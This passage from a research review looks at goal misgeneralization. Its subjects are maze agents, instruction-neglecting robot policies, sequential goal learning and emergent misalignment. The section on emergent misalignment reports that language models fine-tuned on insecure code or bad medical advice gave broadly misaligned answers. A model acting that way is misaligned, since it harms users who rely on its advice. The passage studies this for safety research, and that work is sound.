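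Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red and a green line on black backgrounds. The agents split about evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Most of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore seems to come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

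The experiment also provides independent evidence about availability. The background textures in the original mazes were not equally rich in red, green and blue, so an object could stand out more in one colour channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the colours of the textures directly, without using the agents' choices. When they replaced the textures with black, the difference between the tests with red and green lines largely disappeared. How clearly a channel shows an object therefore seems to affect whether agents use that channel. When two channels show the object equally well, the choice depends on the random seed.

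The account is incomplete. The experimenters trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. The experimenters could not explain this. Agents also do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour for agents in their mazes.

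Some agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The experimenters were likely to find something odd because they searched through many measurements. But they measured each preference on 1,000 test levels, too many for a strong preference to be a fluke. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a designer who trains ten agents has only about a 2% chance of seeing one. Simplicity bias could at most predict what most agents will do, so a designer who deploys a single agent may get an exception.

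### A mouse with more than one goal

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to solve mazes, each with cheese placed in a different-sized region of the top-right corner, from one square to 15 × 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the network trained with the 5 × 5 region. In some test mazes, the mouse it controlled went to the cheese, in others it headed for the top-right corner, and in a few it reached neither.

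The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs in mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. A statistical model then predicted the mouse's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path distance from the fork to the cheese. The model was right 82.4% of the time in mazes it had not seen, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse's choice therefore depended partly on where the cheese was, and it was more likely to go for cheese close to the fork or the corner.

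Mini and colleagues found that cheese that looked closer in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even after they controlled for path length, which measures ease of execution. A mouse that cared only about discounted reward should ignore straight-line distance once path length is known. The researchers interpret the result as a goal activated by visual closeness, which would be an effect of availability. Both distances come from the maze itself, so these measures of ease are independent of what the mouse chose. The evidence for the straight-line effect is not entirely stable, because in a second set of 10,000 runs, the distance from the fork to the cheese did not predict the mouse's choice in some versions of the analysis.

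Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with cheese in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were harder to steer it towards than others.

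So a mouse that often ignored the cheese had still learned to detect it. This weakens one version of the easier-goal argument, in which the network fails to learn the intended goal because the feature it needs is too hard to extract. The network had extracted the feature here, but the feature's effect on the mouse's choice varied.

### Is inductive bias only a tie-breaker?

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, thinks its results count against the common view that training first selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive bias only breaks ties among them. He argues that if reward came first, training with cheese anywhere in the 5 × 5 region should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, since a mouse that only reaches the region will often miss it. Instead, the mouse learned several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others. One was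 to go to the top-right region, which does not by itself maximize reward in training.

One commenter doubted that anyone holds the view Turner was criticizing. If reward had absolute priority over inductive bias, training would nearly always produce a policy that memorized the training data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that. The commenter agreed that inductive bias does more than choose between policies that earn equal reward.

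The maze result is weaker evidence for this than Turner suggests. A policy of heading for the top right, and going to the cheese once it is close, finds the cheese in practically every training maze, as a trained mouse does. It therefore earns about as much reward as a policy that seeks cheese everywhere. The two policies differ mainly when the cheese is far from the corner, which rarely or never happened in the large training mazes, so inductive bias could have broken the tie between them. The result does rule out a tie-break in which "cheese" and "corner" were the only candidates.

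Other evidence suggests that bias can outweigh small differences in reward. The classifiers that kept relying on a simple but noisy feature were less accurate on new examples as a result. In the mazes, the discount factor was 0.999, so a mouse that took five unnecessary steps lost only about 0.5% of its reward, and training put little pressure on it to remove the detour. But misplacing just 2% of the coins in CoinRun produced most of the change in the agent's behavior, so even a small loss can sometimes overcome a bias.

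Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theory covers such near-ties, also ran experiments in grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly generated levels misgeneralized. Agents misgeneralized less when the training method chose levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. Such methods give more weight to the rare levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns little reward. Which goal an agent learns can therefore depend on how often it trains on these levels, even if the two goals remain equally simple.

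Step 4 of the easier-goal argument, that the policy pursues the easier of the goals that fit, also needs to allow for mixtures of goals. A policy may pursue the corner when the mouse is far from the cheese and the cheese when it is near. Making the cheese easier to detect might then only increase the distance at which the mouse turns towards it, and the designer would have to test the mouse at several distances to find out.

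## Which goal agents pursue after training on several tasks

When designers train one policy on several tasks, they usually give it an instruction that names the task. The instruction can make the goal less underspecified, since the agent no longer has to infer it from rewards alone, but the agent learns to use the instruction only if it needs to. If the cheese task always takes place in mazes with a red floor and the bell task in mazes with a blue one, an agent can ignore the instruction and earn full reward by choosing the task from the floor color. "Follow the instruction" and "do the task that matches the floor color" are then coinciding goals, like the cheese and the corner.

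### Instructions and other cues

Starace's conjecture implies that an agent will follow the floor instead of the instruction if the floor is easier to learn. An experimenter could test this by training one group of agents in mazes where only the floor reveals the task and another in mazes where only the instruction does, and recording how long each group takes to learn. The experimenter would then train a third group with both cues and test it in mazes where the cues conflict. If the conjecture is right, the third group will follow whichever cue the separate groups learned faster. The experiments below didn't measure learning speed this way, so they mostly test the looser claim that agents follow whichever cue looks more available.

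*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues explore the possibility that subtle features of the environment work like a hidden instruction and determine which goal the agent pursues.

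This is some evidence against the easier-goal argument. A policy that seeks the cheese in some mazes and the bell in others needs a rule for switching between them, so its shortest program is probably longer than that of a policy with a single goal. If training strongly favoured policies with short programs, policies that switch should be rare unless switching earned more reward. But a choice that looks inexplicable may have a simple cause that nobody has found yet. The agents that chose between a yellow gem and a red line seemed to choose by colour until someone examined the separate colour channels.

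### Robots that neglect their instructions

Some of the largest policies trained on many tasks control robot arms. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements. Its designers usually start with a model pretrained on pictures and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Imitation training doesn't favor tasks that are easier to carry out. If a VLA reaches for the wrong object, the reason is probably the cues it relies on and how often each task appeared in the demonstrations.

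The instruction may add very little to what the camera shows. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with its instructions masked succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, averaged over 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the picture alone nearly determined the right movement, and training did little to make the model learn what the words meant.

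Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested VLAs without the instructions they had been trained with, using LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor π0. The models therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on instructions.

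The tasks in one LIBERO group all take place in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. On these tasks, the models succeeded at least 95% of the time with instructions and about 10% or less without them. VLAs can evidently learn to follow instructions when nothing else reveals the task.

Fang's group tested what happens when the instruction and the scene conflict, which removing the instruction can't show. They gave the models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, such as asking for an object that had only been part of the background during training. Across 50 such tasks, π0.5 carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Both results satisfy Starace's inequality by a wide margin, since the models carried out the old task more often than the one they were given.

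A low score on a new task could also mean that the robot lacks the skill. To check, the experimenters removed the object that the old task required. On the 15 tasks they tested this way, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average for the three models rose from 20% to 40%. So π0.5 could do these tasks more than half the time, but usually didn't when the familiar object was on the table. Some of the gain might come from a less cluttered table, which the experimenters could test by removing a different object instead.

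Fang and colleagues describe the conflict with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

Here a is the action, o is what the camera shows and l is the instruction. The first factor is the preference that the scene alone creates, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations in a scene involve picking up the bowl, so the odds from the scene alone are 19 to 1 for the bowl. If an instruction to pick up the plate multiplies the odds for the plate by only 5, the robot will still reach for the bowl 79% of the time.

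The instruction did push the robots in roughly the right direction, but too weakly. When π0.5 received a new instruction, its attempts to grasp something clustered around both the requested object and the old one, whereas without an instruction they centred mainly on the old one. To amplify the instruction's influence, Fang and colleagues trained a second model without language, compared its proposed movement with the VLA's, and exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its success at the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%.

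### Which cues the robots use instead

*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty* found that policies could often complete tasks using an especially simple cue instead of the instruction. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) trained policies on tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures of objects, as in "put the [picture] into the [picture]". Their most successful version completed 82.7% of the tasks in new arrangements of familiar objects. It still completed 50.8% when they replaced the words with random letters, and 52.4% when they masked the whole instruction, including the pictures.

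This version received the scene as a list of objects that always put the container first, the object to move second, and any irrelevant objects last. "Put the second object into the first" is a very short rule that solves many of the tasks without an instruction. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the list, success fell to 40.9%, even though the policy had its full instruction again. Policies trained on shuffled lists did better, but not as well as the original policies had done with ordered lists.

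These scores depend on more than how much a policy relies on words. Masking the words but leaving the pictures reduced success to 36.3%, which is lower than when everything was masked. Parekh and colleagues suspect this is because every training instruction began with words, so the policy does poorly when an instruction begins with a picture. The robots could also retry after a mistake, so they sometimes succeeded without an instruction.

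When the experimenters allowed no mistakes, how much a policy relied on the instruction depended heavily on the network's design. They compared two policies that received the same list of objects but combined it with the instruction in different ways. Masking the instruction reduced one policy's success from 70.3% to 45.2% and the other's from 72.2% to 7.0%. Both policies had the same simple cue available, so a designer couldn't have predicted this difference from the cue's simplicity.

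Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for the origin of such cues in how people collect robot data. Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million recorded episodes, combines smaller datasets from laboratories with their own robots, cameras and tasks. When three policies trained on it were given the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", which comes from one of these datasets, all three consistently performed "pick up the coke", a task from another. The researchers did not identify which cue caused this.

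They then built a case with a known cue. They trained π0 on a real robot arm with two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. The instruction and the viewpoint had predicted the right action equally well in training, and the policy had learned to use the viewpoint.

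Xing and colleagues measure how closely the viewpoint predicts the task with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the datasets, obtained by adding up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints in each. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C = 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each dataset, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the result falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode belongs to, but a robot needs another cue to choose among the four tasks in it.

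Variety has this effect only if tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each dataset. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but no two tasks shared a viewpoint, one model's success rate in the conflict test dropped to zero.

Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, to the real-robot data had the opposite effect. People watched the robot and scored how often it followed the viewpoint. That score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success in new combinations of viewpoint and instruction rose from 0.2 to 0.75. The new demonstrations included neither of the tested combinations. They showed only that the viewpoint made no difference to the task for the third object.

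Xing and colleagues hypothesize that policies prefer the viewpoint to the words because networks first learn the features that vary most, and the datasets' images differ more than their instructions do. "Pick up the spoon" and "pick up the can" are similar sentences, while two laboratories can look completely different. The researchers measured these differences with separate pretrained networks, without using the policies' choices, so the explanation isn't circular. However, they used different networks for pictures and text, and distances in one network's representation may not be comparable with distances in another's.

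If they are right, the result supports availability more than description length. A program that distinguishes two sentences by a single word is much shorter than one that recognizes a camera angle from pixels, but the camera angle may still be easier for a network that starts from pixels and has seen many similar sentences.

### How easy tasks dominate joint training

In reinforcement learning, a further problem arises because tasks differ in how often the agent succeeds at them. Suppose an instruction names the bell in a fraction f of episodes and the cheese in the rest, and the mouse receives a reward only for reaching the named object. If the mouse hasn't yet learned to use the instruction, it goes for the bell with the same probability p = σ(θ) every time. With success rates q_A for the bell and q_B for the cheese, its expected reward changes with θ as

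dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)[f·q_A − (1 − f)·q_B].

This is the formula for an either-or reward, with each success rate weighted by how often the designers ask for that goal. If they ask for the bell and the cheese equally often, and the mouse reaches the bell in 90% of its attempts and the cheese in 30%, it drifts towards the bell. The drift disappears if they ask for the cheese three times as often as the bell.

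Now let the mouse learn to use the instruction as well. The instruction is a signal of strength s, which the mouse multiplies by a weight c that starts at zero. The log-odds of going for the bell are θ + cs when the instruction names the bell and θ − cs when it names the cheese. With equally common instructions and p = 0.5, the starting gradients are

dJ/dθ = (q_A − q_B)/8 = 0.075 and dJ/dc = s(q_A + q_B)/8 = 0.15s.

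When the designers ask for the cheese, the log-odds for the bell therefore change at a rate of 0.075 − 0.15s². With a clear instruction (s = 1), the rate is negative, so the mouse starts learning to obey. With a weaker instruction (s = 0.5), the rate is positive, so the mouse at first becomes more likely to go to the bell when asked for the cheese. Ease of execution and availability both affect the result, since the easy task takes over only if the instruction is weak enough.

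The mouse would earn the most reward by obeying both instructions, so this error should disappear with enough training. But it can last a long time, like the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues found, because a mouse that nearly always goes to the bell rarely earns the cheese reward that would correct the error.

A designer who looks only at the average score could easily stop training on such a plateau. Suppose nine out of ten instructions name the bell. A mouse that ignores its instructions and always goes to the bell succeeds in 81% of episodes, and a mouse that obeys every instruction succeeds in 84%. The difference between the two mice is obvious only if the designer scores the two tasks separately. Strictly speaking, a mouse that stopped learning this early has not misgeneralized, because it never succeeded at the cheese task in training.

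### What remains after training on tasks in sequence

Designers can also train an agent on one task first and another later. The two tasks then don't compete for the same updates, but what the agent learned from the first can affect what it learns from the second. Brown and Young studied this with agents in 8 × 8 mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, placed at random in a new maze each time. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

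In the first stage, the experimenters trained one agent on each of 12 goal objects, which were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 training sequences, in which some mazes also contained a distractor (an object that didn't affect the reward), brought the total to 298 agents.

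During the test, each maze contained two objects, and the experimenters counted how often an agent reached each one first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included some in colours and shapes that had never been goals.

To test whether an agent's choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses one over the other, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of 10 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects this consistently.

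The agents mostly learned to pursue objects that resembled their training goals, although a broader and apparently simpler goal would have earned the same reward. For example, an agent trained on red crosses with no distractor could have earned full reward by going to any object, a goal that doesn't depend on colour or shape. Yet on average the agents scored objects below reaching nothing before time ran out. Agents whose training included a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

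Brown and Young found that features differed in salience, meaning how strongly training on an object with a feature made an agent seek other objects with that feature. Shapes were usually more salient than colours. The cross was the most salient feature and black was the least. Availability plausibly explains black's low score, because the walls were also black and a network has more trouble picking out a black object against them.

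Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Blue diamonds no longer appeared in the second stage, so the agent was neither rewarded nor penalized for seeking them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. After training on red diamonds and then on red crosses, an agent valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. Gradient starvation is a likely reason, since an agent that already seeks red objects will reach red crosses without learning anything about crosses. The training records of some agents fit this explanation. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it didn't if the new goal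 shared a feature the agent already sought.

As a result, the order of the two stages mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

### A formula for how goals accumulate

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the millions of parameters in an agent's network with ten hidden numbers, w, and calculates how training would change them. The features of an object form a list φ, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its value to the agent is

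v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of saliences. If that object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). Training increases P + τh(P), where h is the entropy of the outcome. The number τ controls how far training goes. Without the entropy term, the value would keep growing for ever, but with it, growth stops when v = 1/τ.

Every update moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the end point is easy to calculate:

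w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, this is a projection. The settings of w that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. If S is diagonal, training divides the difference between the goal's target and current values among the goal's features, in proportion to the squares of their saliences.

For example, two shapes might each have a salience of 2 and one colour a salience of 1. All values start at zero, and the target is 5. The agent first trains on shape 1 in this colour. Shape 1 gets 4/5 of the shortfall of 5 and the colour gets 1/5, so their values become 4 and 1.

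Next, the agent trains on shape 2 in the same colour. The colour already gives this object a value of 1, so the shortfall is only 4. Shape 2 receives 3.2 and the colour another 0.8. The table compares this result with the results of training the same agent in other ways.

| Training | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 + colour | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape 1 + colour, then shape 2 + colour | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
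| Shape 2 + colour only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both objects, alternating many times | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

After both stages, shape 1 still has its value of 4, although the second stage never rewarded it. The colour's value has risen from 1 to 1.8. Shape 2 has reached only 3.2, but would have reached 4 without the first stage.

The model also predicts what the agent will do if both objects appear together. Shape 1 in the trained colour is worth 5.8, and shape 2 in that colour is worth 5. The agent should therefore choose the first object in 69% of the cases where it reaches either one, even though its most recent training was entirely on the second. If the two objects had different colours but the same saliences, each shape would end up at 4 and the order of training would make no difference.

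Salience determines how strong the inhibition is. If the colour had a salience of 2 and the shapes a salience of 1, the first stage would give the colour a value of 4. Shape 2 would then get only a fifth of the remaining shortfall of 1, so its value would be 0.2 instead of 1. An agent that learns a salient feature early may learn almost nothing about what distinguishes its later goals.

The target of 5 is only illustrative. When Brown and Young fitted the model to their agents, τ was 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. All values started slightly or moderately below zero, and S had nonzero off-diagonal entries, so training on one feature could change the value of another. With these fitted numbers, the projection formula gives the cross a value of about 1.6 after training on red crosses alone, but only about 0.3 if training on red diamonds came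 first. The value of red is about −0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Inhibition in the actual mazes can therefore be much stronger than in the example.

The model resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner theory of animal learning, in which an animal learns only to the extent that an outcome differs from what it expected. If a rat already knows that a light means food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Psychologists call this blocking, and it corresponds to an agent neglecting the cross because it already seeks red.

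### How well the model predicts

The fitted model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Its average error, measured as the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that considers every outcome equally likely. Brown and Young also fitted separate feature values to each agent's choices, which took 2,980 parameters and reduced the error to 0.125. The shared model therefore achieved about 89% of the improvement possible for any model that adds up feature values.

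A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204. A version that considered both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. So an agent's history matters, but the order of events seems to matter much less. The worked example suggests why, since training that alternates many times between the two objects gives values of 3.33, 3.33 and 1.67, fairly close to the 4, 3.2 and 1.8 that result from a single sequence.

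Calling the cross "salient" may be circular, because Brown and Young estimated salience from the agents' choices in the test. But they also fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order and 0.264 for the version that considers only the last stage. So salience measured on one set of agents helps predict what other agents will do. Showing that salient features are easier to learn would still require a separate measurement, such as how fast new agents learn to find crosses when colour doesn't help.

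Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained only one agent for each training sequence. Having only one agent per sequence is a serious weakness for comparisons between individual agents, because in the earlier study of colour and shape, agents whose training differed only in the random seed often had opposite preferences. The agent that neglected crosses after training on red diamonds might have neglected them without that training. Averages over dozens of sequences are more reliable, and Brown and Young found persistence, strengthening and inhibition in these averages too.

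The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot represent an agent that seeks red crosses but is indifferent to other red objects and other crosses. A version that allowed combinations of features did worse, but it also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the comparison doesn't settle whether combinations matter. Longer training might also change the results. Brown and Young cite research suggesting that networks sometimes abandon easy shortcuts if training continues long enough, but in their model, further training on the same goal changes nothing once the goal has reached its target value.

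### Shape in some mazes, colour in others

Agents in these mazes relied more on shape, while the agents trained on a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young attribute this reliance on shape to their convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, because other researchers have found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agents in the earlier mazes also used convolutional networks.

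Part of the difference may come from how clearly the agents could see the objects. In the original yellow-line mazes, the line was often missing from the shrunken pictures that the agent saw. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object filled 16 × 16 pixels, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring.

Colour channels probably matter too. Most of the apparent preference for colour in the earlier mazes arose because yellow uses two channels, while red, green and blue use one each. Brown and Young had no yellow objects.

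Salience also varies among shapes and among colours, so "shape" and "colour" may be the wrong categories to compare. In the fitted model, the squared salience is 8.9 for the cross and 6.1 for both the ring and the plus sign. Blue (4.8) and red (4.5) come next, followed by the diamond (3.5) and black (1.6). Whether colour outweighs shape therefore depends on the objects in the experiment. In one comparison, an agent trained on red crosses gave more weight to shape than to colour, while an agent trained on red diamonds did the opposite.

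These numbers don't follow description length in any obvious way. A program can recognize red from a single pixel, but has to compare several to distinguish a cross from a plus sign, so a preference for short programs should have favoured colour. It is also unclear why a cross should be more salient than a plus sign, which has the same two bars turned by 45 degrees. To find out how much the pictures matter, one could train new agents on the same objects at a lower resolution and see whether colour then overtakes shape.

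## Simpler and easier goals in language models

Unlike the maze agents, a large language model already has concepts such as medicine, honesty and cheating when its designers start training it towards a goal. Which goals are simple for it therefore depends on the concepts it has, and designers may be poor judges of how simple a goal is for the model.

### Bad advice about medicine or about everything

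In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it could also give misaligned answers to unrelated prompts. This effect, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more widely, is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

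Such training leaves the goal open. If every example pairs a medical question with a harmful answer, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything" fit the examples equally well, and only questions from other fields can distinguish the two goals.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), a later post from the same research group, compares the two solutions. A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

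The researchers then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine by mixing in good advice from other fields, but this did not work. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. With a smaller share, it learned neither general misalignment nor bad medical advice well. General misalignment disappeared only at a dilution of 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

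A direct penalty did work. The researchers wrote parallel versions of the medical examples for other fields, such as finance, and penalized KL divergence from the original model on them. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

With a weaker penalty, some models still learned the general behaviour, but the penalty kept it too weak to show. These models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

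The researchers compared the narrow and general solutions for three kinds of change to layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The other two were low-rank adapters, one minimal and one larger, which are small additions to the layer's parameters.

To measure efficiency, the researchers scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the model's error on the medical training examples. The general solution's lowest error was below the narrow solution's, and it typically took a smaller change to reach.

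To measure stability, they added noise to each change x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random but perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution's error rose faster in all three cases. The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. These models became generally misaligned.

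The general solution changed the model's behaviour more than the narrow solution did, with about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. A small change in parameters had produced this large change in behaviour, so a preference for small parameter changes and a preference for familiar behaviour would have favoured different solutions.

### Why a condition can be costly

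Carlsmith's toy calculation suggests one reason why behaving badly in general might be simpler for a model than behaving badly in only one domain. If a 50-bit label can pick out any concept in a large model, "give harmful answers" needs one label. "Give harmful answers if the question is medical" needs a second label for medicine and some extra bits to join the two, for a total of more than 100 bits. This assumes that the model has a single concept that covers both bad medical advice and bad behaviour in general. The post leaves open why pretraining would produce such a broad concept.

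A reply under the post offers a different explanation, based on how training measures error. The error on an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer, so one confident mistake can add more error than many slightly uncertain answers. For example, the general model might give every harmful training answer a probability of 0.9, for an average error of 0.11. The narrow model might correctly classify 95% of the questions as medical and give those answers a probability of 0.95, but misclassify the other 5% as non-medical and give those answers only 0.01. Its average probability would also be about 0.90, but its average error would be 0.28.

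A commenter doubted that this happens, since language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The commenter suggested instead that a simple policy has fewer parts to get right, so training reaches a good version of it sooner. That would be an effect of ease of learning. But a condition can also hurt performance without failing outright. For example, a question about an aching jaw might be medical or dental, and a model that is unsure which has to leave some probability on the good answer. The post does not test any of these explanations.

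These results matter for premise 2 of the easier-goal argument, which concerns solutions that fit the training equally well. The general solution fitted better, so ordinary training could favour it even without a simplicity bias. Part of the difference in fit is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the narrow model under an extra constraint. The narrow model's reversion to the general solution after they removed the constraint is better evidence, since both the starting point and the data then favoured bad medical advice and nothing rewarded bad advice outside medicine.

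The origin of the data may also have made the general solution easier. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the bad advice from a short instruction to be misaligned in a subtle, narrow and plausible way. One commenter was not surprised that a model could absorb this instruction more easily than a conditional version. In the commenter's experience, changing a model's whole personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary rule such as "answer well only if the prompt contains this password". Advice that was wrong for another reason, such as coming from outdated textbooks, might generalize less broadly.

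Later studies disagree about how dependable the effect is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training error. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Both results fit the idea that pretraining largely determines which solution is easy to reach.

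*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied, and highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect depended on response length, and after the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The difference in efficiency between narrow and general solutions might also depend on such details.

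*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but its cause as contested. It also cites work in which different judges gave the same answers substantially different misalignment scores. A figure such as 40% is therefore hard to compare across studies, though this is less of a problem when researchers use the same judge to compare two models.

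### Choosing a rule from examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies which rule a model picks up when the examples fit both a simple rule and a complex one.

Researchers trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from randomly generated Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, while in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. Each training sequence came from a new chain, which was equally likely to be order 1 or order 3. An order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so a sequence from an order-1 chain is compatible with both kinds of rule.

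Deora and colleagues tested the transformers on sequences from Markov chains not used in training. They compared the predictions with how often each symbol had followed the most recent symbol earlier in the sequence, and with how often it had followed the most recent three symbols. The predictions matched the one-symbol counts on order-1 sequences and the three-symbol counts on order-3 sequences.

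In a second experiment, the transformers learned to predict a number from d numerical inputs, and in half of the problems only the first d/2 inputs mattered. If there are more than d/2 but fewer than d examples from one of these simpler problems, a rule that uses all the inputs and a simpler rule that uses only the first half both fit the examples perfectly, but they generally give different predictions for the next case. The transformers' predictions were much closer to those of the simpler rule.

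Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a sequence X of length T under chains of order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ log-likelihood of the best fit − [V^s (V − 1) / 2] · log T,

where V is the number of different symbols. The last term acts as a penalty for complexity. Chains of order 3 can produce a much wider range of patterns, so as a group they spread their probability over more sequences and give less of it to any one of them.

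For a sequence of 300 symbols, each one of two kinds, the penalty is 1 · log 300 for order 1 and 4 · log 300 for order 3. If both orders fit equally well, the odds in favour of order 1 are 300³, or 27 million to 1. In practice, order 3 fits slightly better because it can also fit random patterns, and this better fit typically reduces the odds by a factor of about 20.

If the sequence comes from an order-3 chain, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with log T. If each symbol adds 0.05 to the order-3 chain's advantage in log-likelihood, order 3 overtakes order 1 after about 350 symbols.

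This version of Occam's razor works without a prior preference for simplicity, since both orders start out equally probable, but the model must have learned both. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, they kept using three-symbol counts on order-1 sequences. So the preference came from the mixture of tasks in training, not from the architecture alone.

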